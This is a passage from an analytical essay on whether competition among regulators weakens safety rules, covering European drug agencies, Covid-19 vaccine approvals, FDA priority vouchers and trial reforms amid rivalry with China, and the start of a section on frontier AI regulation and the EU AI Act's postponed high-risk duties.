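The agencies could compete more easily on speed and helpfulness than on price. British fees needed Parliament's approval, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament's *Drug licensing*. Feick reports that John Griffin, who had run the British regulator and later the drug industry's trade association, had no doubt that companies "shop around the various regulatory agencies".

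### Faster reviews, mostly before 1995

British researchers John Abraham and Graham Lewis studied how drug regulation changed in Britain, Sweden and Germany, and Davis and Abraham report their figures. In Britain, the processing time for a new drug fell from 154 working days in 1989 to 67 in 1993, while licenses granted each year rose from 57 to 77. Sweden cut its approval times by more than half over the same years, and Germany had halved its times by 1996.

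The British and Swedish reductions came before the 1995 system began, so competition under it cannot have caused them. Agencies may have been preparing for the coming European market, but domestic causes explain more. British companies objected in 1989 to paying a £50,000 fee without a promise of faster reviews, and the Thatcher government was already reforming the civil service along business lines. Swedish companies complained to the national audit office. German companies took their regulator to court, and the health minister abolished it after a scandal over HIV-infected blood. Davis and Abraham found little or no sign that patients had asked for any of these changes, whereas American AIDS patients had campaigned hard for faster access.

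A drug lag cannot explain why the agencies sped up approvals either, except perhaps in Sweden. Britain already had the fastest approvals in the European Community in 1988, and from 1972 to 1983 new drugs reached Germany sooner than they reached France, Italy, Sweden or the United States.

Defenders of the faster agencies attribute their speed to better staffing and management. Davis and Abraham, who criticize the reforms, supply some of the best evidence for this view. In the ten years to 1986, applications to the British regulator rose by 87 percent and its staff by only 9 percent. An understaffed agency leaves applications waiting in a queue, and hiring more reviewers can clear it without shortening any review. The new agency became one of the richest drug regulators in Europe, so it could afford to hire.

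An article from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank that favors free markets, made the stronger claim that European regulators were efficient because the central and national routes competed. It reported that the EMA took an average of 207 days to process applications received in 1997, while the drugs that the FDA approved that year had taken about 460. The comparison probably overstates Europe's advantage, because the Commission could take another 90 days after the EMA's scientific review. The article also praised the EMA's freedom to stop using reviewers who were "incompetent, excessively slow, or adversarial". Dropping incompetent reviewers should improve reviews, but dropping adversarial ones may let problems with a drug go unnoticed.

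Europe lost its lead in speed. Gaffney (2015), in *Among Global Drug Regulators, FDA Still the Best*, reports that by 2013 the EMA was taking around 500 days on average and the FDA about 300. In 2020 the EMA's median was over 400 days and the FDA's was 244, according to an industry analysis described in pharmaphorum's *Improving Europe’s pharmaceutical regulatory framework*. By then the EMA no longer had to compete for many of the newest drugs.

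### What regulators and companies said

For *Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation*, Abraham and Lewis (1999) interviewed 42 people in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain, including regulators, company scientists and the managers who handle companies' applications. At least half of the regulators worried that common European safety standards and competition for fees threatened public health. They felt pressure to "sell themselves" as the fastest reviewers, and Swedish regulators were the most anxious. Most industry interviewees expected no harm.

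Both groups had interests at stake. Companies wanted fast approvals, and national regulators had reason to distrust the new system because they were losing some of their independence to European procedures. But the regulators were also describing pressure on their own agencies, which does not flatter them. The interviews are good evidence that regulators perceived competition, since many believed that a slow, careful agency would lose business.

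They are much weaker evidence that any agency approved drugs it should have refused. Abraham and Lewis tried to check both the regulators' fears and the industry's optimism, but could not because the procedures were secret. Sweden's agency had made checking harder in 1993, when it agreed to the industry's request to stop announcing when it rejected an application.

The House of Commons Health Committee later took up the complaint in *The Influence of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2005), which examined the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the body that replaced the Medicines Control Agency in 2003. Lab Online's *UK legislators demand pharma shake-up* quotes the committee's concern that the need to compete with other European regulators made "a rather lax regime" worse. Moynihan's *Officials reject claims of drug industry's influence* (2004) reports that officials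 had told the committee there was no evidence of unhealthy influence.

In its *Government Response to the Health Committee's Report* (2005), the UK government refused to consider moving drug-safety monitoring out of the agency that licensed the drugs. But it promised more openness, including a public report on the reasoning behind each new license. It also announced a strategy to strengthen the British drug industry within Europe.

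### Evidence on safety

*Regulating the drugs industry transparently*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, reports that between 1993 and 2004 Britain withdrew almost twice as many drugs a year for safety reasons as in the previous two decades. Critics of competition would expect such a rise, but it has other possible causes. A drug withdrawn in 1995 may have been licensed in the 1980s, before agencies competed. Britain was also licensing about a third more new drugs a year in 1993 than in 1989, which left more to withdraw later. Regulators may also have become quicker to act on reports of harm.

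The count also combines drugs that reached Britain by every route. A better test would compare how drugs reviewed by the fastest agencies and by slower ones fared after approval. Feick wrote ten years after the system began that it was hard to prove systematically, beyond citing single cases, that the industry had captured the agencies. The American studies of faster review had much better data and found little harm on average.

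### What limited undercutting

A lenient agency could not force other countries to accept a drug. Under mutual recognition, agencies in those countries often raised "serious concerns" about the reference agency's decision, and talks to resolve them often failed. The company could then ask for binding arbitration by the EMA's committee, but fewer than 4 percent of disputes reached that stage. Companies usually withdrew their applications from the countries that objected.

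An agency that approved a doubtful drug therefore put mainly its own country's patients at risk. This resembles the version of the two-country game in which the lax country's taxpayers pay for bank failures and neither country gains by loosening its rules. A company that wanted to sell in ten countries also had reason to choose an agency that the other nine trusted, because choosing a careless one would have reduced its sales.

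A company could avoid a ruling under this safeguard by withdrawing its application. The drug could then stay on sale in the reference country, and nobody settled whether the objection was right. The Commission and the European Parliament read a 2004 reform as requiring arbitration of unresolved disputes even if the company withdrew.

The same reform reduced companies' choice by making the central route compulsory for new active substances in four disease areas, including cancer. Cancer World (2017) dates the requirement for cancer drugs to November 2005. The Commission and the Parliament had wanted to include all new active substances, but most national governments resisted. The European consumer organization BEUC had long favored central approval because it expected stricter safety controls. Even the most innovative companies preferred to keep their choice of route, although convenience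 may have mattered to them as much as leniency.

European governments thus did roughly what models of a race to the bottom imply they should. They gave the most important decisions to a common regulator and left the rest to national agencies.

### Britain after Brexit

Leaving the EU took Britain out of this system. The MHRA's head told a committee of the UK Parliament that Brexit had been "particularly disruptive", because the EMA had also been based in London and the MHRA could no longer share work across Europe. The MHRA now regulated a much smaller market on its own. The danger now was that companies would apply to Britain late or not at all, rather than that they would take their fees to another European agency. One contributor to a report by ABPI (2024), the industry's trade association, argued that Britain needed "even greater flexibility" in how it assessed drugs to compete internationally.

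Since January 2024, companies have been able to ask Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, for a shorter review if a foreign regulator on its list, such as the FDA or the EMA, has already approved the drug (MHRA, *International Recognition Procedure*, 2025). The company must submit the foreign regulator's full assessment, with only personal information redacted. The MHRA still makes the final decision (Eglovitch, *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure*, 2024).

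The procedure has two routes, A for simpler cases and B for others. MHRA (2026) gives the deadlines and typical times for September 2026.

| Application | Deadline, days | Median time, days |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, route A | 60 | 60 |
| Recognition, route B | 110 | 109 |
| Full British review, new active substance | 210 | 86 |
| Full British review, established medicine | 210 | 200 |

A new drug could therefore get a full British review faster than recognition under route B. These figures cover one month, and the MHRA may put its best reviewers on the most important drugs. But they suggest that recognition mainly saves the agency effort and only sometimes saves time.

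Much of that effort goes into changes to existing licenses. PDA's *Understanding the UK's International Recognition Procedure* reports that the agency approved 453 submissions through recognition in January 2025, all of them changes of this kind. The agency wants to do at least half of its evaluations of new innovative drugs itself, according to Citeline's *'At Least Half' Of Novel Drug Filings To Take National Assessment Route*, which would leave up to half resting largely on foreign reviews. It approved 39 new drugs in the year to March 2026, according to RAPS's *MHRA touts uptick in approvals in 2025-2026 annual report*.

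Britain has lost less independent review than this may suggest. Before Brexit, any drug approved by the central route could automatically be sold in Britain, often after experts from two other countries had led the review. But British experts sat on the committee and could question the evidence before it reached a decision, whereas now they see a foreign assessment after the decision. If recognizing routine foreign approvals frees British reviewers to study new drugs properly, the drugs Britain still reviews itself may get closer scrutiny than before.

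The larger risk is that the company chooses which foreign approval to present. If one regulator on the list starts to accept weaker evidence, the drugs it approves can reach British patients too. Several other countries could object under the European system, but only the MHRA can object in Britain. It can still refuse, but a reviewer with 60 days and a favorable foreign report is less likely to keep asking for more data the way Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

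## Covid-19 vaccine approvals in 2020

In 2020 drug regulators in several countries reviewed the first Covid-19 vaccines within months of one another, often the same product, while governments competed openly to be first. If fear of falling behind other countries easily weakened drug approval, it should have done so then. Russia and China allowed vaccines into use before large trials had finished. The United States, Britain and the European Union sped up their reviews but waited for results from large trials.

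### Russia and China move first

Russia registered its vaccine, Sputnik V, on August 11, 2020, after testing it on 76 volunteers. It had not yet started the phase 3 trial, the large trial that tests whether a vaccine prevents disease. The vaccine's name recalled the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957, and President Vladimir Putin announced the registration as a world first. China had begun giving experimental vaccines to selected groups, such as medical workers, in July. Abbas and Babar (2021), in *Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US*, point out that the Chinese company Sinopharm's vaccine also went into use before its phase 3 trials ended.

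In the bottom row of the earlier two-country table, a government that expects its rival to loosen does best by loosening too. Russia had loosened openly, but the American, British and EU regulators did not follow. One reason is that Russian registration did not allow sales of Sputnik V in the United States or the EU, so Western companies lost no customers at home by waiting for their trial results. Their governments could still lose time and prestige.

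### The FDA's two-month standard

The main pressure on the FDA came from the American presidential election. President Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before November 3, and the FDA could move fast by granting an emergency use authorization, which allows the use of an unapproved product in a crisis if its potential benefits outweigh its risks. The agency had already used this power badly when it authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 after Trump promoted it, then revoked the authorization in June. In August, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn greatly exaggerated the benefits of plasma from recovered patients at a press conference with Trump, and had to correct the claim publicly.

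That summer the FDA decided that vaccine makers should monitor trial volunteers for side effects for a median of at least two months after the last dose, which means that at least half the volunteers had to reach two months. Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led panel of the House of Representatives, that the agency chose this period after reviewing when harmful effects tend to appear. In its guidance, the agency also asked for at least five severe Covid-19 cases in the placebo group, according to GBH (2020).

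The FDA sent the formal guidance to the White House in September, and the White House did not clear it. On September 23 Mark Meadows, Trump's chief of staff, told Hahn to drop the guidance because it would delay approval. Trump called it "a political move" that evening. Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine regulator, then sent Hahn the World Health Organization's proposed criteria, which were stricter.

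*How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues, 2020) describes how FDA scientists got around the White House. A committee of outside vaccine experts was due to meet on October 22, and the agency publishes briefing papers before such meetings. On October 6, more than two weeks early, staff posted the papers with the two-month standard in an appendix. The White House got about an hour's notice and cleared the formal guidance later that day.

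Two administration officials told reporters the White House had been reviewing the guidance, not blocking it. Another said Meadows was only worried about confusing companies in the middle of their trials. But Trump's tweet on October 6 supports the FDA's account. He called the guidance "another political hit job" that would make it harder to approve vaccines before the election.

The standard probably delayed the American decision by days or weeks. Pfizer announced on November 9 that the vaccine it had developed with the German company BioNTech worked, and it applied to the FDA on November 20, once it had the follow-up data. Pfizer might also have analyzed its results sooner under a looser standard. Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day by then, so even a short delay did harm, although the scarcity of the first doses limited it.

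### Why the standard held

Eight senior FDA directors had warned in *USA Today* on September 10 that political interference could destroy the agency's credibility. The outside advisers' meeting also gave staff a way to publish the standard without White House approval. Hahn, the head of the FDA, also had some protection because Trump was unlikely to fire him weeks before an election.

Drug companies supported the standard, whereas banks had usually fought stricter capital rules. Dyer reports in *Covid-19* that on September 8 the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, promised to apply only after phase 3 trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. Executives from Johnson & Johnson and Merck asked the government to release the guidance, and the biotech industry's trade association made the same request in a public letter.

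The companies had commercial reasons to want a strict standard. People might refuse a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed, and a published standard would stop a rival from applying first with less data. Johnson & Johnson and Merck were well behind Pfizer, so a rule that slowed the leader did them little harm. That motive does not explain why Pfizer's chief executive publicly expressed faith in the FDA's standards on the morning the briefing papers appeared. Daniel Carpenter, who had studied the FDA's last-minute approvals, told Kaplan and colleagues that few people in industry wanted to seem to be working "on the president's timeline".

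FDA officials also feared losing the public's trust. Hahn refused to change the guidance because the press would report any change and confidence in vaccines would fall further. Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the agency's vaccine officials, argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence would depend on how rigorous the criteria were, including the length of follow-up. A vaccine could end the pandemic only if millions of healthy people chose to take it, so quick approval by a regulator the public distrusted would have achieved little.

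Bank supervisors rarely face this restraint. Few depositors at Royal Bank of Scotland knew or cared how many people the FSA had assigned to it, so the FSA could be lenient for years without losing the public's trust.

### How the reviews differed

The dates below are for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The Canadian dates come from Lythgoe and Middleton (2021), in *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration*, and the rest come from Abbas and Babar.

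| Regulator | Review began | Authorized | Kind of authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (MHRA) | October 1 | December 2 | Temporary emergency supply |
| Canada (Health Canada) | October 9 | December 9 | Authorization with conditions |
| United States (FDA) | November 20 | December 11 | Emergency use authorization |
| European Union (EMA) | October 5 | December 21 | Conditional marketing authorization |

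Britain used a rolling review, in which a company sends data in batches as its trial produces them, so reviewers could do much of their work before the final results arrived. Pfizer sent the last of its data on November 23, and the MHRA authorized the vaccine nine days later. The EMA also ran a rolling review, but Pfizer did not formally apply there until November 30.

The British authorization allowed the temporary supply of an unlicensed product. The European one was a license, valid for a year at first and conditional on more data. *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* explains that EU governments could have used the same kind of emergency exception as Britain, but preferred to wait for the EMA. The British ministers who credited Brexit for their country's speed were wrong, because Britain was still under EU medicines law until the end of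 2020 and used an exception that law allowed.

The FDA usually reanalyzes a company's raw data, while the MHRA and the EMA typically rely on the company's own reports, according to CNN (2020). The FDA also put Pfizer's results before its outside advisers at a meeting on December 10.

The American process was not stricter in every way. *Did the FDA Understaff Its Review of the Pfizer/BioNTech Vaccine?* (Doshi and Herder, 2020) reported that the FDA had apparently assigned one clinical reviewer and one statistician to do months of work in three weeks. POGO's *Avoiding the Subject* found that the EMA published details of impurities and differences between batches that the FDA left out of its public documents. The EMA had examined these problems and found them acceptable.

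Britain probably benefited from the FDA's strict standard. The FDA had demanded two months of follow-up, and Pfizer finished sending its data to the MHRA three days after it applied in the United States, so British reviewers probably had that follow-up too. The FDA's rule, set for the largest drug market, shaped the evidence that Pfizer could offer regulators everywhere else.

### The quarrel over Britain's decision

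The UK government declared that Britain had "led humanity's charge against this terrible disease". The EMA replied that its own longer procedure was more appropriate, a statement that RTÉ's *EU criticises 'hasty' UK approval of Covid-19 vaccine* called unusually blunt. DW's *UK approves BioNTech vaccine* reports that Peter Liese, a German member of the European Parliament, called the British decision "problematic" and advised EU countries not to copy it.

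Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious-disease expert, told CBS that the British had "really rushed through that approval". Fortune (2020) reports that he later denied meaning to suggest sloppiness. According to Fox News, he also said the FDA had to move more slowly because so many Americans were skeptical of vaccines. June Raine, head of the MHRA, insisted that the agency had cut no corners.

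The evidence since then favors Raine. A lawyer for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) said that, according to its expert evidence, rolling review had not made the vaccines or the trials less safe or effective. The inquiry's chair, Hallett, agreed in April 2026, writing in *Module 4 Chair's Statement* that the vaccines had gone through rigorous trials and approval. Abbas and Babar argue less convincingly that regulators must have been careful because they later renewed or upgraded the authorizations. The renewals suggest that the vaccine was good, but even a careless review would have approved a good vaccine.

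Britain's lead increased the pressure on other regulators. On December 2 Meadows summoned Hahn and Marks to the White House. According to press reports, Meadows demanded on December 11 that Hahn resign if the FDA did not authorize the vaccine that day. The FDA did so, but Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that it would go ahead, so the threat sped up authorization by a day or so at most. The EMA moved its decision forward from December 29 to December 21, citing new data from the companies, while German ministers were publicly impatient. Rivalry may therefore have sped up the decisions by days, but there is no sign that it changed what evidence the FDA or the EMA accepted.

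### Side effects after approval

Britain authorized the AstraZeneca vaccine on December 30, 2020, and the EU followed on January 29, 2021. The United States never authorized it. In March 2021 doctors and regulators in several European countries, including Norway, Denmark and Germany, warned of rare blood clots combined with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. These countries had given the vaccine mostly to people of working age, while Britain had given far more doses but mainly to older people, in whom these clots are rarer. By early April Britain's regulator, the MHRA, had counted 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses. Britain then began offering people under 30 a different vaccine.

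These cases are poor evidence that Britain approved the vaccine too quickly. Lythgoe and Middleton studied four vaccines and found that a median of about 17,000 people had received the vaccine in trials before authorization. At four cases per million doses, a trial of that size has about a 1 in 15 chance of producing even one case. The EMA took a month longer than the MHRA and approved the same vaccine. American authorities paused use of Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine in April 2021 after six similar cases in nearly seven million doses.

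Britain's first warnings about the clots came from abroad. Hallett found that British authorities identified safety concerns quickly, but recommended that regulators get up-to-date patient data from across the country. The benefits of vaccination were much larger than this harm. Hallett cites an estimate that the vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023, and the University of Liverpool's *Comprehensive review sheds light on rare blood clotting syndrome* reports a higher risk of blood clots after Covid-19 infection than after vaccination.

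### Trust and uptake

Sputnik V had an efficacy of 91.6 percent in results published in February 2021, close to that of the Pfizer vaccine. Yet in a survey that month by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 62 percent of Russians said they did not want it. Russia had been the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine, but at the start of July fewer than one in five Russians had received a dose. That month, almost 87 percent of adults in England had received at least one.

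Russia probably lost some trust by registering Sputnik V before its main trial, but it is hard to say how much. Russians were warier of vaccines than most Europeans before the pandemic, and those who refused Sputnik V mostly mentioned side effects. Early registration also did not get the vaccine into the richest markets. The EMA began reviewing Sputnik V in March 2021 and had not approved it by the end of 2022.

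Britain authorized a vaccine before the United States did and still vaccinated more of its adults, so speed alone did not destroy trust. The United States did not reach 70 percent of adults until August 2021. Existing trust in the authorities seems to have mattered more. Hallett blames distrust of authority, along with false information online, for lower uptake in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities in Britain. The FDA had lost credibility over hydroxychloroquine and plasma, which gave its officials more reason to avoid another visible concession. Nobody can show that the two-month standard raised American uptake, but officials' belief that weakening it would be harmful helped to keep it in place.

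This lesson is hard to apply outside an emergency. Journalists covered a dispute over how long to follow trial participants, which would normally interest only specialists, so officials knew the public would notice if they relaxed the standard. By contrast, patients with incurable cancer often want a drug before the evidence is complete, and few other people pay attention to the FDA's decision. Covid-19 infections were also so common that large vaccine trials produced results within months, which made the wait much shorter than usual.

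The emergency also makes it hard to attribute the faster reviews to foreign rivalry. Lythgoe and Middleton report that the FDA's median review took 21 days for Covid-19 vaccines, compared with 12 months for the new vaccines it approved between 2010 and 2020. With so many people dying, regulators would have hurried even if no other country had been developing a vaccine.

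## Drug trials, faster reviews and rivalry with China

American officials now describe drug development, like AI, as a contest with China that the United States could lose. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services, repeats a national commission's warning that the country has only years to act before it risks losing military and economic advantages in biotechnology.

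The current complaint is about where companies run phase 1 trials, the small trials in which people first take a new drug. The earlier complaint was that American patients waited too long for new drugs, but more than half now reach the American market first.

### China's reforms and its share of trials

In 2015 China's drug regulator had a backlog of about 20,000 applications, and the government ordered it to clear them. The regulator also told companies to check the trial data behind many of their applications, and companies withdrew most of these applications. So the reform tightened enforcement as well as speeding up reviews. Since 2018 a company has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. In September 2025 China cut this to 30 working days for some innovative drugs, and HHS reports that applicants must commit to starting the trial within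 12 weeks.

China has looser rules for trials that researchers, rather than companies, set up to test treatments such as cell and gene therapies. A researcher with funding can start testing in people, while a comparable American trial might take years to begin. HHS concedes that China's approach weakens oversight and quality control.

China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021. In 2024 China registered over 7,100 trials of all kinds, 39 percent of the global total. Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said China was starting four times as many phase 1 trials as the United States, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026).

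HHS says global companies spent over $137 billion in 2025 on licenses for drugs developed in China. Totals like this usually include payments that are due only if a drug succeeds, so companies have probably paid much less so far. HHS also cites a projection that Chinese companies' drugs will make up 35 percent of FDA approvals by 2040 if current trends continue.

The loss of business is easier to see in drug trials than in most of the banking cases. But companies were testing drugs abroad long before China became a serious rival. Cooley notes that in 2010 HHS found that more than half of trial sites were outside the United States.

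### Why American trials start later

Makary said a company needs an average of 380 days to get a first trial cleared in the United States and 220 in China. HHS's timings show that the FDA's formal review is only a small part of the American delay.

| Step in the United States | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| From asking for an early meeting with the FDA to applying for a trial | 380 days on average | Up to 60 days' wait for the meeting, and the company's own laboratory and manufacturing tests |
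| Review of the application | 30 days | The FDA |
| Ethics approval and contracts | Up to 13 months | Hospitals and review boards |

The FDA's 30-day review is comparable in length to reviews in China and Australia. The 380 days depend heavily on a company's experience and its drug's complexity, and HHS reports a range of almost 700 days between companies.

HHS blames the FDA for part of the wait because the agency never clearly explained what it needs before a first trial, so companies guessed and often did too much. Some submitted more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps in storage, when the FDA wanted only enough to cover the length of the trial. The FDA thinks clearer instructions could save a company 6 to 12 months. Saving even six months would more than close the 160-day gap with China without making the trial less safe for patients.

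Once the regulator has let a trial begin, China's advantage comes mainly from factors other than regulatory review. *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, an article by Mikhail, a senior FDA official, reports that phase 1 trials that may take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China. Much of that difference probably comes from how fast hospitals open trials and find patients. HHS cites a study in which fewer than 5 percent of American cancer patients were treated in a trial, though more than 70 percent were willing to be. Trials also cost less in China, whose government has invested heavily in biotechnology.

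HHS does not estimate how much each of these causes contributes. Its timings suggest lighter safety rules explain little of China's lead in ordinary trials but may explain more in cell and gene therapy.

### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that promised companies a decision on a drug within one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a drug must serve one of five national priorities to qualify. One priority, moving drug development and manufacturing to the United States, concerns dependence on other countries. The others are public health crises, breakthrough treatments, unmet medical needs and affordability.

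The first approval, for an American-made generic antibiotic in December 2025, fits the worry about foreign suppliers. Other vouchers had more to do with drug prices at home. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) reported that companies had repeatedly received vouchers alongside deals to cut their prices. FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for a presidential news conference.

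The FDA says it kept the same legal standard for approval. The vouchers also offered rolling review, which Britain had used for Covid-19 vaccines. Rolling review removes delay without weakening the standard.

Staff accounts suggest that enforcement did become softer. Perrone spoke to seven anonymous current or recently departed employees. Two people working on Lilly's obesity pill, Foundayo, said the company wanted the FDA to cut its 60-day check for missing information to one week, and the two sides settled on two weeks. A senior official told reviewers who raised gaps in the application that they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Senior officials, not the staff who had studied the data, voted on approvals. The FDA maintains that the decision stayed with the center that normally handles each drug.

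Two senior officials declined to sign approvals because they doubted the program was legal, according to Perrone's sources. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, said there was no scientific precedent for reviewing a drug in one to two months. The FDA had reviewed Covid-19 vaccines faster than that, but those reviews were for emergency use and drew on far larger trials. RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

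In practice, the program was less reckless than its target suggested. Reuters found in January 2026 that reviewers had delayed a decision on Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of a death, a seizure and a blood clot. They also delayed bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder, over doubts about its trial data.

The FDA rejected bitopertin in February, after four months. Its trial had succeeded on a surrogate endpoint, but Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* reports that the agency objected to relying on it instead of evidence about patients' health. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* quotes a former FDA official who took the rejection as a sign that "the system works". But the same article reports that Vinay Prasad, who ran a different FDA center,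 had signaled opposition in December when the review team asked for more time. The rejection shows that a voucher did not guarantee approval, but it does not show that staff were free to decide.

Foundayo best illustrates the possible harms of fast review. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that the FDA approved it on April 1, 50 days after filing and 294 days before its ordinary deadline. Staff were already reviewing it in January, so the review took longer than 50 days. The FDA required Lilly to study possible heart and liver risks in a trial already under way, with a final report due by July, according to BioSpace's *Lilly's new obesity pill linked to 'serious' safety signals*. Lilly says such requirements are standard for new medicines.

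The trial found no sign of liver damage and no higher heart risk than with insulin glargine, a diabetes treatment, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Under the ordinary deadline of January 2027, reviewers could have seen those results before deciding. Instead, patients took the drug while the FDA waited for the results, which in effect let Lilly submit part of the evidence after approval. In return, patients got the pill months sooner, although Novo Nordisk was already selling an obesity pill.

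FDA Commissioner Makary left in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, cites a November Reuters report that the FDA had shelved the program, though HHS says it is still running. The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months early. Career scientists again set the review timelines for the nine remaining drugs. The rivalry with China did not ease between May and November, so Makary's departure explains the program's decline better than any change abroad.

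### Measures to speed up trials

Operation TrialBlazer, which HHS launched in June 2026, is a much more direct response to China. Its stated purpose is to keep early trials in the United States, and both parties in Congress have made similar proposals.

European governments have also been trying to attract trials. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would shorten the deadlines for authorizing them. The British government aimed to cut the time to set up a trial from about 250 days to 150 by March 2026.

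| Measure | Effect on the safety rule | Stage it had reached |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer FDA instructions on data for first trials | None, only less delay | In use |
| Expedited pilot with outside advisers | Less delay, if the advisers are independent | Applications from companies closed in October 2026 |
| One ethics review for a trial at several hospitals | None, only less delay | FDA considering a rule in June 2026 |
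| Fewer animal studies before some first trials | Lower level | Draft guidance |
| Letting low-risk trials start after a notice to the regulator, as in Australia | Narrower scope | Proposals in Congress |
| One main trial for approval instead of two | Lower level | Draft guidance |
| EU Biotech Act's trial deadlines | Less delay | Proposed in December 2025 |
| British 150-day target | Less delay | Target date of March 2026 |

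In the expedited pilot, institutions such as university hospitals and contract research companies will help drug companies prepare their applications and advise the FDA on them. The FDA can still stop a trial. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported in August that the agency would choose the institutions by the end of the year and accept the first trial applications in 2027, so there are no results yet.

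The pilot's weak point is that a company could come to depend on a friendly adviser, a worry that Europe's competing drug agencies also raised. If an adviser is too lenient, only the FDA can catch the mistake. MRCT Center's *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) supports faster first trials but warns of conflicts of interest and added cost and complexity. The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) opposes the pilot as proposed, although the center thinks working with outside institutions could improve applications.

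The plan to cut animal testing reduces the evidence needed before people take a drug. HHS argues that some animal studies produce no useful information, for instance when doctors already know a type of drug well. If so, the change corrects a flaw in the rule. It would be riskier for a drug that works in a new way, and HHS says it will take that into account.

Australian-style notification would be a larger change. In Australia, some trials can begin once the company has notified the regulator, and HHS says a trial can start within 70 days of the final trial plan. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, proposed testing a similar system for low-risk trials, and Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, drafted a plan to give outside organizations a role in oversight. These were still proposals in July. They fit the economic models' prediction that foreign competition will weaken rules on trials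 first, though the FDA's 30-day review is a small part of the delay Congress wants to fix.

The proposal to accept one main trial is the most significant weakening on the list, and rivalry with China explains it least well. FDA draft guidance from 2019 treated two good trials as the standard approach. The 2026 draft makes two trials one option among several and widens the circumstances in which a single trial, with supporting evidence, is enough. FDA officials justify the change by citing advances in biology and better data. The FDA was already relying more often on single trials before China became a major competitor. A company that ran its one trial in China could also benefit from the looser standard, so the change gives it little reason to run the trial in the United States instead.

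### Pressure toward stricter rules

In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent had tested only in China, and asked for a trial in several countries comparing the drug with standard treatment. A trial that is quick and cheap to run in China is worth less to a company if the FDA demands another one elsewhere.

In talks on renewing the user fees that Congress created in 1992, American officials have also discussed charging more for applications without American trial data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). A higher fee would not make drugs safer, because it would apply even if the foreign trial was excellent. It would protect the American trial business without lowering any safety standard, and companies that want to sell in the United States could not easily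 avoid it.

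## Frontier AI rules and the argument from competition, 2024 to 2026

American companies and officials often argue that AI safety rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that a patchwork of state rules "risks bogging down innovation". Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, arguing that in a global AI competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

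Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, collects these statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to rebut them. Abiri finds three complaints behind them: that compliance spending leaves companies less money for development, that reviews delay new models in a field where a few months matter, and that researchers and investors move to countries with looser rules.

The argument from competition has had mixed results. The US government dropped its main executive order on AI safety because of it, but American states passed new laws, the European Union began enforcing its rules on frontier models, and China kept binding rules of its own.

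### Europe postpones one set of duties and enforces another

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. General-purpose models include frontier models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators have postponed only the high-risk duties.

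The delay was part of a general campaign to cut European regulation. According to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, the campaign responded to two 2024 reports on Europe's economy, one of them Mario Draghi's on competitiveness. In November 2024 European leaders called for a "simplification revolution", and the Commission has since proposed ten packages of changes in fields from farming to chemicals. It published the AI package, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on November 19, 2025. Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The package took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

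Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now have until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026. Systems built into products have until August 2028, a year later than before. The preamble to the new law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check them, which resulted in "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

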